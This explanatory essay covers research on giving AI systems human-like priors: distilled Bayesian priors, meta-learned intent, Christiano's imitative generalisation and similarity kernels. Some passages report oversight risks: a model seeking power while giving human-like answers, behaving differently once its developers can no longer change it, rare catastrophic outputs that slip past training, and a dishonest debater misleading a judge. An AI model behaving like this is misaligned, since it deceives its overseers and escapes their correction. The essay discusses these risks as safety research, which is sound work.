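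McCoy and Griffiths tested the distilled network on 56 languages kept out of this training. They compared it with a Bayesian learner built by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, and with an ordinary network of the same design that started from random weights. The ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score, while the distilled network needed only slightly more than the Bayesian learner. The distilled network never took more than two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

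This speed let them try the network on real English, which was impractical for the Bayesian learner. They used 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The distilled network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The gap was wider with less training text. When small networks were trained on 1/32 of the text, the distilled one scored 51.2 and the ordinary one 57.4. The distilled network also did better on long chains of phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", as expected from a prior that includes repetition.

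*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on this work, denies that the simulations show rapid learning of English. The improvement on the full text is small enough to make that objection plausible. The result is stronger for formal languages, where the new tasks closely resembled the training tasks.

### Logical concepts, and one that came out backwards

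Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, applied the method to concepts such as "green or a triangle". Their prior generates logical formulas and favours short ones. They drew 10,000 concepts from it, trained a network on them with MAML, and compared its answers with those people gave in earlier experiments.

In one of these experiments, each object had four features, each with two possible values. People learned whether nine objects belonged to category A or B, then classified all sixteen possible objects. No single feature sorted the nine correctly, although the first feature alone got seven right. The distilled network accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 98 per cent for the Bayesian model that supplied the prior. A network with random starting weights accounted for none of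 it, because it gave every object a 0.52 chance of being in category A. The same brief training was evidently too little for that network to learn anything, so the comparison shows how quickly the distilled network learns but doesn't show what an ordinary network could eventually do.

The network did badly on a concept that needs a longer formula, in which an object belongs to category A if its third and fourth features match. After training on eight objects, the network classified all eight correctly and with confidence, but it tended to misclassify the eight new ones. Four of the new objects fitted the rule. By the end of their own training, people put those four in category A 65 per cent of the time on average, and the other four 32 per cent of the time. The network's averages were 29 per cent for the four that fitted the rule and 65 per cent for the four that didn't.

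Marinescu and colleagues report that the network accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in people's answers for this concept. The reversal doesn't show in that figure because half of the sixteen objects were training examples. The researchers think the network failed because concepts of this kind have a low prior probability and so rarely appeared among the 10,000. The Bayesian model itself favoured the right answer only slightly, with averages of 56 and 44 per cent. A distilled prior is therefore least accurate for meanings that were unlikely under the original prior, and a new case may well require one of those.

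### Learning what people usually want

Distilling a prior requires writing it down first, and nobody has written a good one for human goals. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn one from demonstrations instead. Many reward functions fit a few demonstrations of one task, but different tasks have a lot in common, so demonstrations of other tasks can help narrow them down. For example, a household robot should avoid the furniture and keep a reasonable distance from people whether it is fetching a cup or a book.

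Their method assumes that a demonstrator is more likely to take a path, τ, if its total reward, R(τ), is higher:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a reward function assigns to the demonstrations, so a lower loss means a better fit.

A neural network with starting weights θ computes the reward. For each training task, the method splits the demonstrations into two groups. The inner update uses the first group to adapt the weights to that task:

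φ = θ − η · ∇L₁(θ)

The gradient, ∇L₁, is the direction in which the loss on the first group rises fastest, so the update moves a small step, η, the other way. The outer update then checks the adapted weights, φ, on the second group and changes the starting weights:

θ ← θ − λ · Σ ∇L₂(φ)

The sum runs over a batch of tasks, and λ is another step size. This gradient measures how a change in θ would affect the loss after the inner update. Training therefore makes the starting weights easier to learn from, even if they don't fit any particular task well.

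One test used overhead pictures of a simple world containing three objects chosen from a set of a hundred. One object was the goal and the other two were obstacles. The demonstrator preferred walking on dirt to walking on grass. After a few demonstrations, the meta-trained network had to assign rewards to the same objects in a new arrangement. With fewer than about ten demonstrations, it did much better than the alternatives, though a network trained from scratch caught up at around twenty. The meta-trained network also kept its advantage with objects that had not appeared in meta-training.

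A harder test used simulated houses, shown from the agent's first-person view. The agent had to walk to something or carry an object from one place to another. The table gives the success rates after five demonstrations of a new task.

| Starting weights | Carrying, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Walking, familiar houses | Walking, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned | 52.3% | 56.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
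| Random | 42.4% | 48.1% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary training on all tasks | 37.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.7% |

In the bottom row, a network trained to do well on all the tasks at once later learned new tasks worse than a network that started from scratch. McCoy and Griffiths also found that ordinary training on their pooled languages worked much worse than MAML. In both studies, earlier tasks helped more when the network was trained to adapt to new ones.

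Xu and colleagues assume that every demonstrator follows the formula above, so they learn a prior over rewards for only that kind of planner. More tasks would therefore not remove the ambiguity between wishes and mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann described. For example, if all the demonstrators avoided a doorway because they wrongly believed it was locked, the learned prior would favour rewards for avoiding that doorway.

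### Whether a set of starting weights is a prior

Each of these three methods produces a single set of starting weights, not a distribution over candidate meanings. Researchers justify calling these weights a prior with a 2018 result by Erin Grant and colleagues, who showed that in simple models, taking a few training steps from a learned starting point gives the same answer as Bayesian inference with a prior centred on that point.

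Suppose a model has a single weight with a learned starting value of 5, the new examples fit best at 9, and each training step covers half the remaining distance. One step gives 7. A Bayesian learner with a bell-shaped prior centred on 5, who trusts the prior and the examples equally, also arrives at 7. But a second training step gives 8, and after ten steps the value is 8.996. The Bayesian answer stays at 7, so the starting value acts as a prior only if training stops at the right moment.

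Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, base much of their criticism on this. They found that McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When they extended training to 55 passes, the network's fit to the training strings kept improving while its predictions for other strings got worse, most clearly in languages where nearly all the test strings were new. They add that the 2018 result holds only under conditions that McCoy and Griffiths' network doesn't meet. Xu and colleagues had already acknowledged that the result is a coarse approximation for deep networks.

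Well and colleagues also object to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. One of the languages consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As, the network had a perfect score. They then tested it on every length up to 1,000 As. It correctly predicted where the string would end for up to 38 As, but for longer strings it predicted the end too early. With 100,000 training examples, the limit was only 45. A learner that had found the rule "the same number of Bs as As" would make no such errors at any length.

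The network had done more than memorise its examples, since 38 is over twice the longest length it had seen. Only about one string in five million in this language has more than 38 As, so an ordinary test would almost certainly miss the fault. Examples can hardly distinguish "equal numbers" from "equal numbers up to about 40", and the network behaved as if it had learned the second.

Well and colleagues tested only one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had published, although they see no reason to expect the others to differ. The distilled network still learned from far fewer examples than an ordinary one, so distillation did give it a useful inductive bias. But that bias is not the preference for simple rules that McCoy and Griffiths wrote into their program.

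A method that learns an actual distribution would avoid part of this dispute. Rochussen and Fortuin (*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, 2026) learn a prior distribution over a network's weights from a collection of data sets. They start from the problem that people have beliefs about a prediction task but none about the network's individual weights.

### A distilled prior tuned on human answers

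For the number game, Lake and colleagues use a different kind of distillation that needs no further training for each new concept. Their network receives the examples and a question together, such as "16 belongs; does 4?", and outputs a probability. They trained it on 100,000 sets of examples generated by Tenenbaum's Bayesian model, in a version with 5,084 candidate meanings.

Training of this kind pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer. Suppose the program generates many games in which 16 is the only example, and 4 belongs to the concept in 67 per cent of them. The network can't tell these games apart, so it minimises its expected loss by answering 0.67, which is also the total posterior weight of the meanings that contain 4. It therefore learns to give the average over meanings without computing it. Its weights stay fixed afterwards, so nobody has to decide when to stop training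 on a new concept. On 51 sets of examples kept for testing, its answers correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997.

The network copies the Bayesian model almost perfectly, including its faults, so Lake and colleagues trained it further on people's answers to 178 other sets and used 26 more to decide when to stop training. The table compares the result with several alternatives on the 51 test sets. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual proportions of people who said a number belonged.

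| Model | Correlation with people | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model with refitted prior weights | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with refitted prior weights and likelihoods | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network after distillation only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network trained on human answers only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network after distillation and human answers | 0.81 | 0.153 |

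The network needed both stages because human answers to 178 sets were too few to train it on the game from scratch, but enough to correct it once it had learned about multiples, powers and intervals.

Refitting only the prior weights barely helped, and it slightly lowered the probability that the model gave to people's answers as a whole. One reason is that no choice of prior weights can reproduce some of what people do. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model rules out "numbers ending in 6" whatever the prior, because 78 doesn't end in 6 and the rule therefore has a likelihood of zero. Yet the tuned network's answers partly follow that rule. They also fit "even numbers" with a weight of 0.46, compared with 0.05 in the Bayesian model.

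Some of the failure probably came from having only 178 sets to estimate 5,084 prior weights, since many of the meanings would rarely have fitted any of the examples. But the model that also refitted the likelihoods had 518,569 adjustable numbers and improved a great deal after learning from the same sets, so the form of the meanings seems to matter more than their weights. However, with that many numbers the model could turn a meaning into almost any pattern from 1 to 100, so its success doesn't show which change of form was responsible.

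The prior still matters, since the fit became much worse when Bazigaran and Sohn removed it. But once the weights are roughly right, adjusting them further seems to help little unless the list contains meanings that people actually use. For example, a developer who carefully weighted a list of sharply defined rules for "harm" might still miss how people apply the word, because people see some cases as clearer examples of harm than others.

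Tuning a network on human answers also teaches it people's mistakes. In another of Lake and colleagues' tasks, people learned what invented words meant from examples that paired short phrases with rows of coloured circles. Some words stood for a colour and others for an operation, such as repeating a colour, but people sometimes gave one circle for every word, even the operation words. This mistake accounted for 24.4 per cent of people's errors, 10.4 per cent of the distilled network's and 44.4 per cent of the tuned network's. Making human errors makes a network a better model for a psychologist, but a worse one for someone who wants a machine to follow the rule that people were trying to learn.

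### Where the family of tasks comes from

Each of these methods requires choosing training tasks instead of a prior over meanings. Xu and colleagues state the usual assumption that a new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. If it doesn't, the learned prior must itself be extrapolated to the new task.

Choosing the tasks is hard, even in a domain as simple as formal languages. McCoy and Griffiths first considered using Yang and Piantadosi's prior, which had worked very well for the Bayesian learner. But when they drew 10,000 languages from it, 94.4 per cent contained only one string. A Bayesian learner can search such a prior for the few interesting languages that fit its examples, but those languages would rarely appear in the random draws used to train a network. McCoy and Griffiths therefore had to write a different prior to get useful tasks.

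A prior learned from one family of tasks can mislead the learner on a task from outside it. Suppose the ten uniform bags of marbles all came from one factory, and the next bag comes from another that mixes its colours evenly. After drawing one black marble, the learner gives the next a 0.92 chance of being black, when the true chance is one half. If the next marble is white, the estimate drops to one half at once, so the mistake does little harm as long as the learner keeps drawing. But a learner that had to act after the first marble would act on the wrong estimate.

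A more cautious learner could add a level to the model and estimate how much factories differ. It would then need bags from several factories and a prior over how much factories can differ, which it could learn only from a still wider collection. At each level, some assumptions lead to the same predictions for every task so far but different predictions for the next. For example, "breed names refer to the animal" and "breed names refer to the animal in photographs taken by people" fit the same collection of labelled pictures, but they could lead to different labels for pictures from an automatic camera that somebody sorted by location.

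The learned prior is still useful despite this regress, because assuming that huskies are named in the same way as poodles and beagles is much safer than choosing arbitrarily between the dog and the snow. The higher levels of a hierarchical model are also often easier to learn, because every bag provides evidence about α, while evidence about a particular bag's contents comes only from that bag.

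Suitable tasks are hard to find for values. A robot could learn from Xu and colleagues' household tasks that people dislike collisions, but in all of those tasks the features of a good outcome occur together. To learn how a concept should change when its features stop occurring together, a system would need to train on cases where this happens and someone supplies the right answer afterwards. Developers can produce as many such cases as they like with dogs and backgrounds. There are far fewer historical cases for concepts like death, and a system trained on all of them would still have to assume that the next change resembles the earlier ones.

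## Using human judgement as the prior

People can often tell that a rule is silly before they have seen a case that refutes it. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed using this ability. Developers would ask people how plausible each candidate rule is and how it applies to new cases. Machine learning would search through huge numbers of rules and examples, which people can't do. Barnes renamed the proposal imitative generalisation, because the final network imitates the way people generalise.

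### What people do and what the machine does

Christiano starts with an organisation that has a set of past questions with known answers, D, and wants forecasts for a set of new questions, D\*. If both sets are small, it can hire a forecaster to study D and then answer everything in D\*, with no machine learning. If D\* is too large for that, the forecaster can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn from those answers to predict how the forecaster would answer the rest.

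This fails when D contains billions of examples, because nobody can study them all. To address this, Christiano introduces a document, z, that describes what there is to learn from D. For forecasting, z might contain a few models of how trends continue, some background assumptions and estimates of many quantities. For dog breeds, z would be a guide to labelling the photographs. Each possible z describes one or more candidate meanings in a form that people can read.

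Developers can ask people for the prior of a given z, and for its likelihood on a single example, P(y | x, z), where x is the item and y its label. The aim is to find the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

with the sum running over all the labelled examples in D. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without the denominator, which is the same for every z and so doesn't affect which one wins. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an explanatory essay on the proposal, adds that the sum assumes independent examples.

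Each judgement concerns one example or one document, so nobody has to read all of D. But a search might need billions of judgements, so people make some of them and networks learn to predict the rest. The table shows how *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* divides the work between people and networks.

| Step | What people do | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing documents | Write some, or show how they would improve one | Learns to make similar changes and searches among the results |
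| Judging plausibility | Say which of two documents is more plausible | Learns to predict these judgements, which gives log Prior(z) |
| Judging fit | Take z as true and judge how probable a label is for one example in D | Learns to predict these judgements and adds them up over D |
| Choosing z | Keep judging documents like those the search has reached | Finds the document with the highest total, z\* |
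| Labelling new cases | Use z\* to label a random sample of D\* | Learns to imitate these labels and applies them to the rest of D\* |

People compare two documents at a time because few could assign a probability to a whole document. They must also keep judging while the search runs, because a network trained only on their judgements of early, poor documents would have to extrapolate to the better ones found later.

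The network that predicts P(y | x, z) learns only to predict what a person would say after reading z. When a reader worried that it might store its own facts about D, Christiano pointed out that this would not help it in training, which never rewards it for being right about the world. Anything learned from D must therefore go into z, where people can judge it.

The formula picks out one z, but that z can express uncertainty, for example by stating that each patient with some disease infects between 2 and 3 other people. The first term then becomes a penalty for how far the beliefs in z depart from people's prior beliefs (minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). Barnes notes that the best z would then match what a Bayesian would believe after seeing all of D. This holds exactly only if the second term averages the log-likelihoods of the meanings that z allows, rather than taking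 the logarithm of their average likelihood. *Notes on Learning the Prior* expresses doubt that the concrete versions so far would produce more than the single most probable document. Losing the uncertainty would matter, because in the number game a model that picked one meaning predicted people's answers much worse than a model that averaged over possible meanings.

### Scoring the two husky rules

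Suppose D contains 1,000 labelled photographs, with every husky on snow. Two guides are identical except that one describes a husky as a large, wolf-like dog and the other as a picture with a white lower half. People who follow either guide assign a probability of 0.98 to the correct label for each photograph. They find the first guide much more plausible, giving it a prior of 0.01 and the second a prior of 0.000001. These numbers are illustrative.

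| Guide | Human prior | Log prior | Log-likelihood of the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | 0.01 | −4.6 | −20.2 | −24.8 |
| White lower half | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −20.2 | −34.0 |

The totals differ by 9.2, which corresponds to odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the dog. These odds come entirely from the human priors, since the photographs fit both guides equally well.

People then use the winning guide to label a random sample of D\*, which includes some huskies on grass, and a network learns to imitate their labels. The network no longer has to generalize from snow to grass by itself, because the people who read the guide have already done so and its new training set contains both.

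One reader objected that the imitating network would still have a strange prior. Christiano answered that neural networks do well when their training examples are a random sample of the cases they will be used on, and that developers can collect as many of these examples as they need. Another reader pointed out that two networks with different architectures would still disagree about some inputs. More labels from D\* should reduce that disagreement, whereas more photographs of huskies on snow could never have corrected the original error.

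With dog breeds, we could simply ask people what "husky" means, since they could look through D and write their own notes. Asked about this kind of alternative, Barnes explained that the scheme is for cases where nobody could learn from all of D, perhaps because the relation between appearance and breed is too complicated to infer from a few examples. In those cases, people supply the prior and the likelihoods, and the machine does the updating.

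Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked how the proposal differs from training a system to predict well and penalising it for explanations that sound fishy. According to Barnes, nothing would ensure that such explanations reflect the reasoning that produced the predictions. In her scheme, a document scores well only if people who use it predict well.

Another reader, Sanghyeon Seo, illustrated the difference with two battles: 50 soldiers beat 5, and 150 beat 15. Both results fit the rules "the larger army wins", "an even number beats an odd one" and "an army exactly ten times larger wins". If the next battle is 50 against 10, only the first rule predicts a winner. People would choose that rule because the other two are absurd, and the network would then learn to predict what people conclude from it.

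### Failures too rare to appear in training

Suppose people supply N answers for training, and the trained network then answers 10N more questions of the same kind. In a comment on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the network could give catastrophic answers at random, with a 1 in 10N chance on each question. It would then have about a 90 per cent chance of giving none during training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards.

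Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees good behaviour only on average. He still thought the proposal would be an advance, because developers can work on rare failures if they can recognise them. In adversarial training, for instance, they search for inputs that make a network give wrong answers and then train it on those inputs. This requires knowing which answers are wrong, and z is supposed to supply that knowledge.

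Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. When a reader asked about this common weakness, he conceded that a classifier trained by his method would still have it.

The imitating network may also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Rohin Shah's warning that a system might want power and give human-like answers only to get it. The essay adds that real questions are never a perfect random sample. Even if people had labelled their sample of D\* perfectly, a network could behave differently after a certain date, for example, or once it detected that its developers could no longer change it.

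This danger is smaller than the one Barnes wanted to avoid, in which a model gives misleading answers to every question its overseers can't check. If people can use z to answer such questions, they can compare the model's answers with their own on any sample they choose. A model that misled them every time would be easy to catch, but one that did so once in a billion answers would not.

### Knowledge that words carry badly

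Searching for z is hard because z is a text, and words can't be adjusted in the small steps that gradient descent uses to improve a network's weights. Christiano suggested training a model to imitate people writing or revising documents. The model would represent possible documents as points in a compact space of numbers, which a computer could then search.

This plan rests on the hope that learning to imitate the revisions is easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching the space of human-like documents is easier than searching the space of neural networks. He found both plausible. Barnes was more guarded in her interview with AXRP (2021), where she thought it unclear whether one of the changes needed to make the search practical would "break everything".

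Even a successful search could exploit people's judgement, much as an agent searching for low carbon dioxide readings may falsify the sensor. It would tend to find documents that people overrate, perhaps because they are well written. Collecting fresh judgements corrects errors in the network that predicts people's opinions, but not errors in the opinions themselves.

Some knowledge may not fit into a text of any reasonable length. People recognise dogs partly by unconscious habits they can't describe, and a vision model uses far more detail than a written guide could hold. Barnes considers a blind person who has to label photographs using only written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges by calculating with individual pixels, then how to combine the edges into ears and tails. Pictures could shorten such a guide for a sighted person, but it is much less clear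 what would help people understand how proteins fold.

Her alternative is to make z a neural network with notes on its parts. A note might state that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears or that the last neuron indicates a husky. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. People would judge whether the annotated network is plausible and use it to label the examples in D. The notes could leave parts of the network unexplained, so the blind person could rely on a unit that detects floppy ears without knowing how it does so.

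The notes could be false. If a note called a boat detector an ear detector, people who relied on it would label dogs wrongly, and the z that contained it would score badly. But if a note called a snow detector a husky detector, people would still label D correctly, because every husky in D is on snow. To catch this error, they would have to notice that the supposed husky detector takes no input from the units for fur, ears or tails, and give that structure a low prior.

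This brings the proposal close to Chris Olah's idea of Microscope AI, in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves instead of running the network as an agent. Imitative generalisation would search directly for a network that people can understand. OpenAI's collection of pictures showing what image networks respond to is somewhat encouraging, because the team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. But recognising useful features is much easier than understanding a network well enough to reproduce all its predictions.

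### A guide that tells people to copy the network

On AXRP, Barnes described an awkward competitor, a z that tells people to copy the output of a big neural network. The husky figures show why it is hard to rule this z out with a sensible human prior. Suppose the network gives every correct label in D a probability of almost 1, and people find the instruction as implausible as the snow rule. Its log prior is then −13.8 and its log-likelihood is about zero, so its total is about −13.8, well above the wolf-like dog's −24.8.

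With 1,000 photographs, people would have to give the instruction to copy the network a prior below about one in 60 billion for the wolf-like dog description to remain more probable. With 10,000 photographs, the prior would have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁰. Each photograph favours the instruction because people following a written description are only 98 per cent sure of the label, while the network is almost certain. If the instruction came out more probable, people would label D\* by copying the network, and its extrapolations would replace theirs.

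A readable z therefore has to predict almost as well as the network, or the network will score better on the objective. Barnes hopes that if a network contains some structure that people could understand, a z that describes this structure will beat one that is an instruction to trust the network. Both would predict equally well, and people would find the first more plausible. She called this "sort of doable" but very confusing.

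Ordinary training creates a similar pressure outside the formula, because developers may not bother with z if training a network directly on D is cheaper and gives better predictions. Christiano expected several difficulties with using z. Finding z might be much harder than fitting a network, predicting people's answers for any z might be harder than predicting answers from D, and doing both at once could add more. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve these technical problems, unless they turned out to be impossible.

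He was more concerned that the results would be no better than a person could manage after reading a few pages, and worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on D. Better results would require z to contain much more than one person could read.

### Judging a document too large to read

For larger documents, Christiano turned to two methods for helping people with questions that are too hard for them. In amplification, a person divides a question into smaller ones, AI systems answer those, and a model learns to imitate the person who has this help. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. With these methods, z could be a whole library. Two systems might debate what to predict for one item, assuming everything in the library is true. Each would cite a few passages, and the judge would need to read only those.

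Imitative generalisation would also help debate. On AXRP, Barnes described a debate over a physics problem in which one side recommends using the conservation of energy and the other recommends analysing the forces. Neither side has a proof that its method is better, only experience with many problems. To settle this within the debate, the judge might have to go back through all those problems. With imitative generalisation, the machine goes through D once, and debaters can later cite the conclusions in z about when each method works.

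A library might be too long to write down. Christiano suggested a second model that could supply any part of it on request, such as the trillionth word. He thought a plain sequence of words would probably be unworkable and preferred a tree, in which each complicated item leads to slightly simpler ones, down to items a person can read. The model would then only need to explain one step at a time.

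Finding the relevant passages may be manageable, since someone labelling a photograph of a husky doesn't need to read about poodles. Judging the prior is harder because it covers the whole library at once. Ngo objected that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple claims, and that he had no idea how to assign one to a combination of many large claims. Multiplying their separate probabilities wouldn't work, because the claims may affect each other in complicated ways.

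Barnes replied that people would need only to judge whether a change made z more or less plausible, which is easier than giving it a probability. She also argued that nobody has a better prior than the best one people could form with AI help, since people who thought a network's prior was better could adopt it. Ngo had said that science exists because people's priors are poor, but Barnes thought science mostly adds data. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data. Her reply to Ngo is fair where data can settle the matter. In the husky example, though, the data couldn't distinguish the two guides, so a mistake in people's prior would have led to mistakes in the labels for D\*.

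A judgement of the whole can go badly wrong. Suppose z contains 1,000 claims and people think each has a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If they all restate one claim, the chance is 0.99, about 23,000 times as high. Someone who misjudged how the claims were related could be off by more than the factor of 10,000 between the two husky guides.

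Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argues in *Learning the smooth prior* (2021) that this is a serious obstacle. If each claim in z depended on only a few others, people could judge small groups of claims and combine the results. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why Irving thinks this condition doesn't hold when a language model supplies the claims.

Such models often represent sentences as points in a space, with similar sentences close together. Irving imagines moving in small steps from a sentence about huskies looking like wolves to one about ripe tomatoes being red. The first step might change "large" to "big", and the next might replace "looks like" with "is closely related to". Each sentence would make almost the same claim as the one before it, but the last would be unrelated to the first. No boundary would separate the sentences that depend on the first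 from those that don't, and a model could always generate more sentences close to any given one.

The essay supports this with an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, whose model produced chains of mostly grammatical sentences in this way. A real model can produce only finitely many sentences of a given length, but even a few hundred closely related claims would be too many for a person to consider together. In one chain, "I can't do it" was next to "I can do it". If z included both claims, it would be contradictory and its prior would be zero. To avoid this, the model might have to attach a probability to each claim, which would make the library even harder to judge.

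Irving considers a weaker hope, that judgements about groups of n claims are enough to work out the probability of the whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't hold in general. The version below changes one event in that example so that the individual probabilities match too. The claims that the die shows 1 or 2 and that it shows 1 or 3 stay the same.

| Third claim | Probability of each claim | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
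|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| The die shows 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Someone who checked every claim and every pair of claims would find no difference between the two cases. Yet in the first case the three claims can't all be true, while in the second they are all true whenever the die shows 1. A dishonest debater could cite the pairs as evidence that the claims in the first case might all be true. A judge could check three claims together, but similar examples exist for groups of any size.

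This doesn't rule the method out, because real collections of claims may rarely have such a structure. Shah suggested finding a way to prevent arguments that rely on the assumption where it fails. It might also be enough to show that such arguments always have a short rebuttal. Irving wanted researchers to learn when the assumption fails so they would know what safety margin to leave. He had also suspected that the best version of Christiano's proposal would turn into debate with cross-examination, in which each side can question the other about its earlier claims, but by the time he finished writing he no longer quite believed this.

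### When AI systems help with the judging

Using AI to judge z creates another problem, because z was meant to avoid relying on how a network extrapolates from D to D\*, and the systems that help people use the library are networks too. If they learned to help with snowy photographs and then had to help with grassy ones, their inductive bias would again affect the labels.

A reader raised this objection with Christiano, who answered that developers should never train a helper on D and then run it on D\*. They could instead train one helper on both sets or a separate one on each. In amplification, for example, people could begin on D\* without help and build up the assistance step by step.

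Something similar could happen when people judge the prior. If a passage in z changes the labels in D\* but not those in D, a helper might never have dealt with it during training. Christiano expected the training to prevent this, because a system arguing against z could point to the passage as needless complexity, and the passage would then already have come up in the debate over whether z is plausible.

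These answers are reasonable, but they depend on amplification or debate working on questions whose answers nobody can check. Poor assistance on D would eventually lead to wrong predictions, but D\* has no labels to reveal the problem, so people would have to trust that an honest debater can defeat a misleading one. In 2020 Christiano thought it was unclear whether either method would work at all, let alone meet the higher standard his proposal requires.

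If they do work, z might seem unnecessary. Lukas Finnveden, another reader, suggested that z makes amplification more capable but no safer. Barnes thought the distinction between capability and safety wasn't very clear. When only a huge data set can answer a question, people can go through all of it each time, refuse to trust the model, or hope the model is right. The first two limit what the system can do, and the third is unsafe. A good z would let people answer more of these questions without taking that risk.

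### From a library to the network's weights

About a year after his post, Christiano had moved away from the idea of z as an enormous library that a second model reads out. He thought z would have to reflect something more like the structure of the network developers would get by training directly on D. That network's weights already compress what it learned from D, so z needs to capture no more than the weights do to compete with it. He therefore expected z to be roughly the size of the weights and to look quite a lot like them.

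This makes the size of z less of a problem, but it becomes harder to ensure that people can read z. Christiano set aside the limits on people's time and first asked whether someone with plenty of time could use such a z to reason about new cases. If so, he expected it to be straightforward to extend the approach to people with limited time. But he admitted that the task seemed really hard and might in some sense only restate the original problem.

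Irving also thought that z would probably end up as the weights, or as something that preserves their structure. *Notes on Learning the Prior* concludes that the proposal may then turn back into Microscope AI, where most of the work is understanding the network. The author was unsure whether to give up on the rest of the proposal, but had come to think that the difficulties of judging large collections of claims were fundamental. In a comment on the essay, Irving agreed that they are hard to avoid. If part of what a network knows is statistical, he saw no way to explain it to people without some simplifying assumption about how the claims depend on each other.

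People's judgement would still have a role if z were a network. Someone who found that a network identified huskies by snow alone would reject it without having to test it on a photograph of a husky on grass, whereas an engineer who measured only its accuracy on D would have no reason to reject it.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs the full procedure, even on dog photographs, and no direct successor seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Thinking loosely on how different pictures of scalable oversight fit together* (Africa, 2025), an informal note, uses the same vocabulary. It describes debate and other methods based on human feedback as pushing a model's alien prior towards the human one in particular places, and assumes for simplicity that there is a single human prior. Barnes's scheme also needs the people judging z to recognise a bad rule after a search has selected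 it for seeming plausible. A trial with dog breeds could easily test whether they can, since the experimenters would already know which photographs show huskies.

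## Human-like representations and language as sources of a prior

Almost anyone can judge whether two things are alike, which is easier than judging a whole library of claims. These judgements reflect part of a person's prior, because people tend to extend a label from one case to others that seem similar. Similarly, a neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers and tends to give similar answers to inputs with similar representations. If developers could bring the similarities between a network's representations closer to people's similarity judgements, the network might extend concepts as people do, without anyone having to write or judge a rule.

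### How similarity determines an extrapolation

In a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, similarity determines the extrapolation completely. The learner has a prior over functions, each of which gives a score to every possible case. A similarity function, or kernel, k(x, x′), sets this prior by specifying how strongly a high score for x should lead the learner to expect a high score for x′. Once the learner knows the scores y of some labelled cases, its best estimate for a new case is

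ŷ = K\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here K contains the similarities among the labelled cases, and K\* contains their similarities to the new case. If there is only one labelled case and its similarity to itself is 1, the estimate is its label multiplied by its similarity to the new case. Brown and Young's formula for agents in mazes has the same form, and their salience matrix determines the kernel.

Suppose a learner has seen a photograph of a husky on snow, scored +1 for "husky", and one of a poodle on grass, scored −1. Kernel A gives two photographs a similarity of 0.8 if they show the same kind of animal, plus 0.2 if they show the same kind of ground. Kernel B swaps the two numbers. The labelled photographs share neither animal nor ground, so the estimated score for a new photograph is its similarity to the husky photograph minus its similarity to the poodle photograph.

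| Photograph | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow (labelled +1) | +1 | +1 |
| Poodle on grass (labelled −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Husky on grass | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Poodle on snow | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Both learners fit the labels perfectly, and neither learner's uncertainty indicates that they disagree. The remaining variance for each new photograph is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32 with either kernel.

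### Learning values with borrowed similarities

Suppose a household robot steals some sweets and its owner scolds it. We want the robot to avoid other actions the owner would consider harmful, not just those involving sweets. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether judging similarity as people do helps AI systems generalize this way.

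They began by working out how a wrong kernel affects a learner's estimates. In their simplest case, a learner knows the scores of two actions and has to estimate the score of a third. Suppose both known scores are 1, the two known actions have a similarity of 0.2 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.6 to the new one. The estimate is then 0.6 × 2 / (1 + 0.2) = 1. If the learner puts the similarity to the new action at 0.3 instead of 0.6, the estimate falls to 0.5. If it makes an equally large mistake about the two known actions, putting their similarity at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the estimate falls only to 0.8. Mistakes about how old cases relate to new ones therefore cause larger errors than mistakes about how old cases relate to each other.

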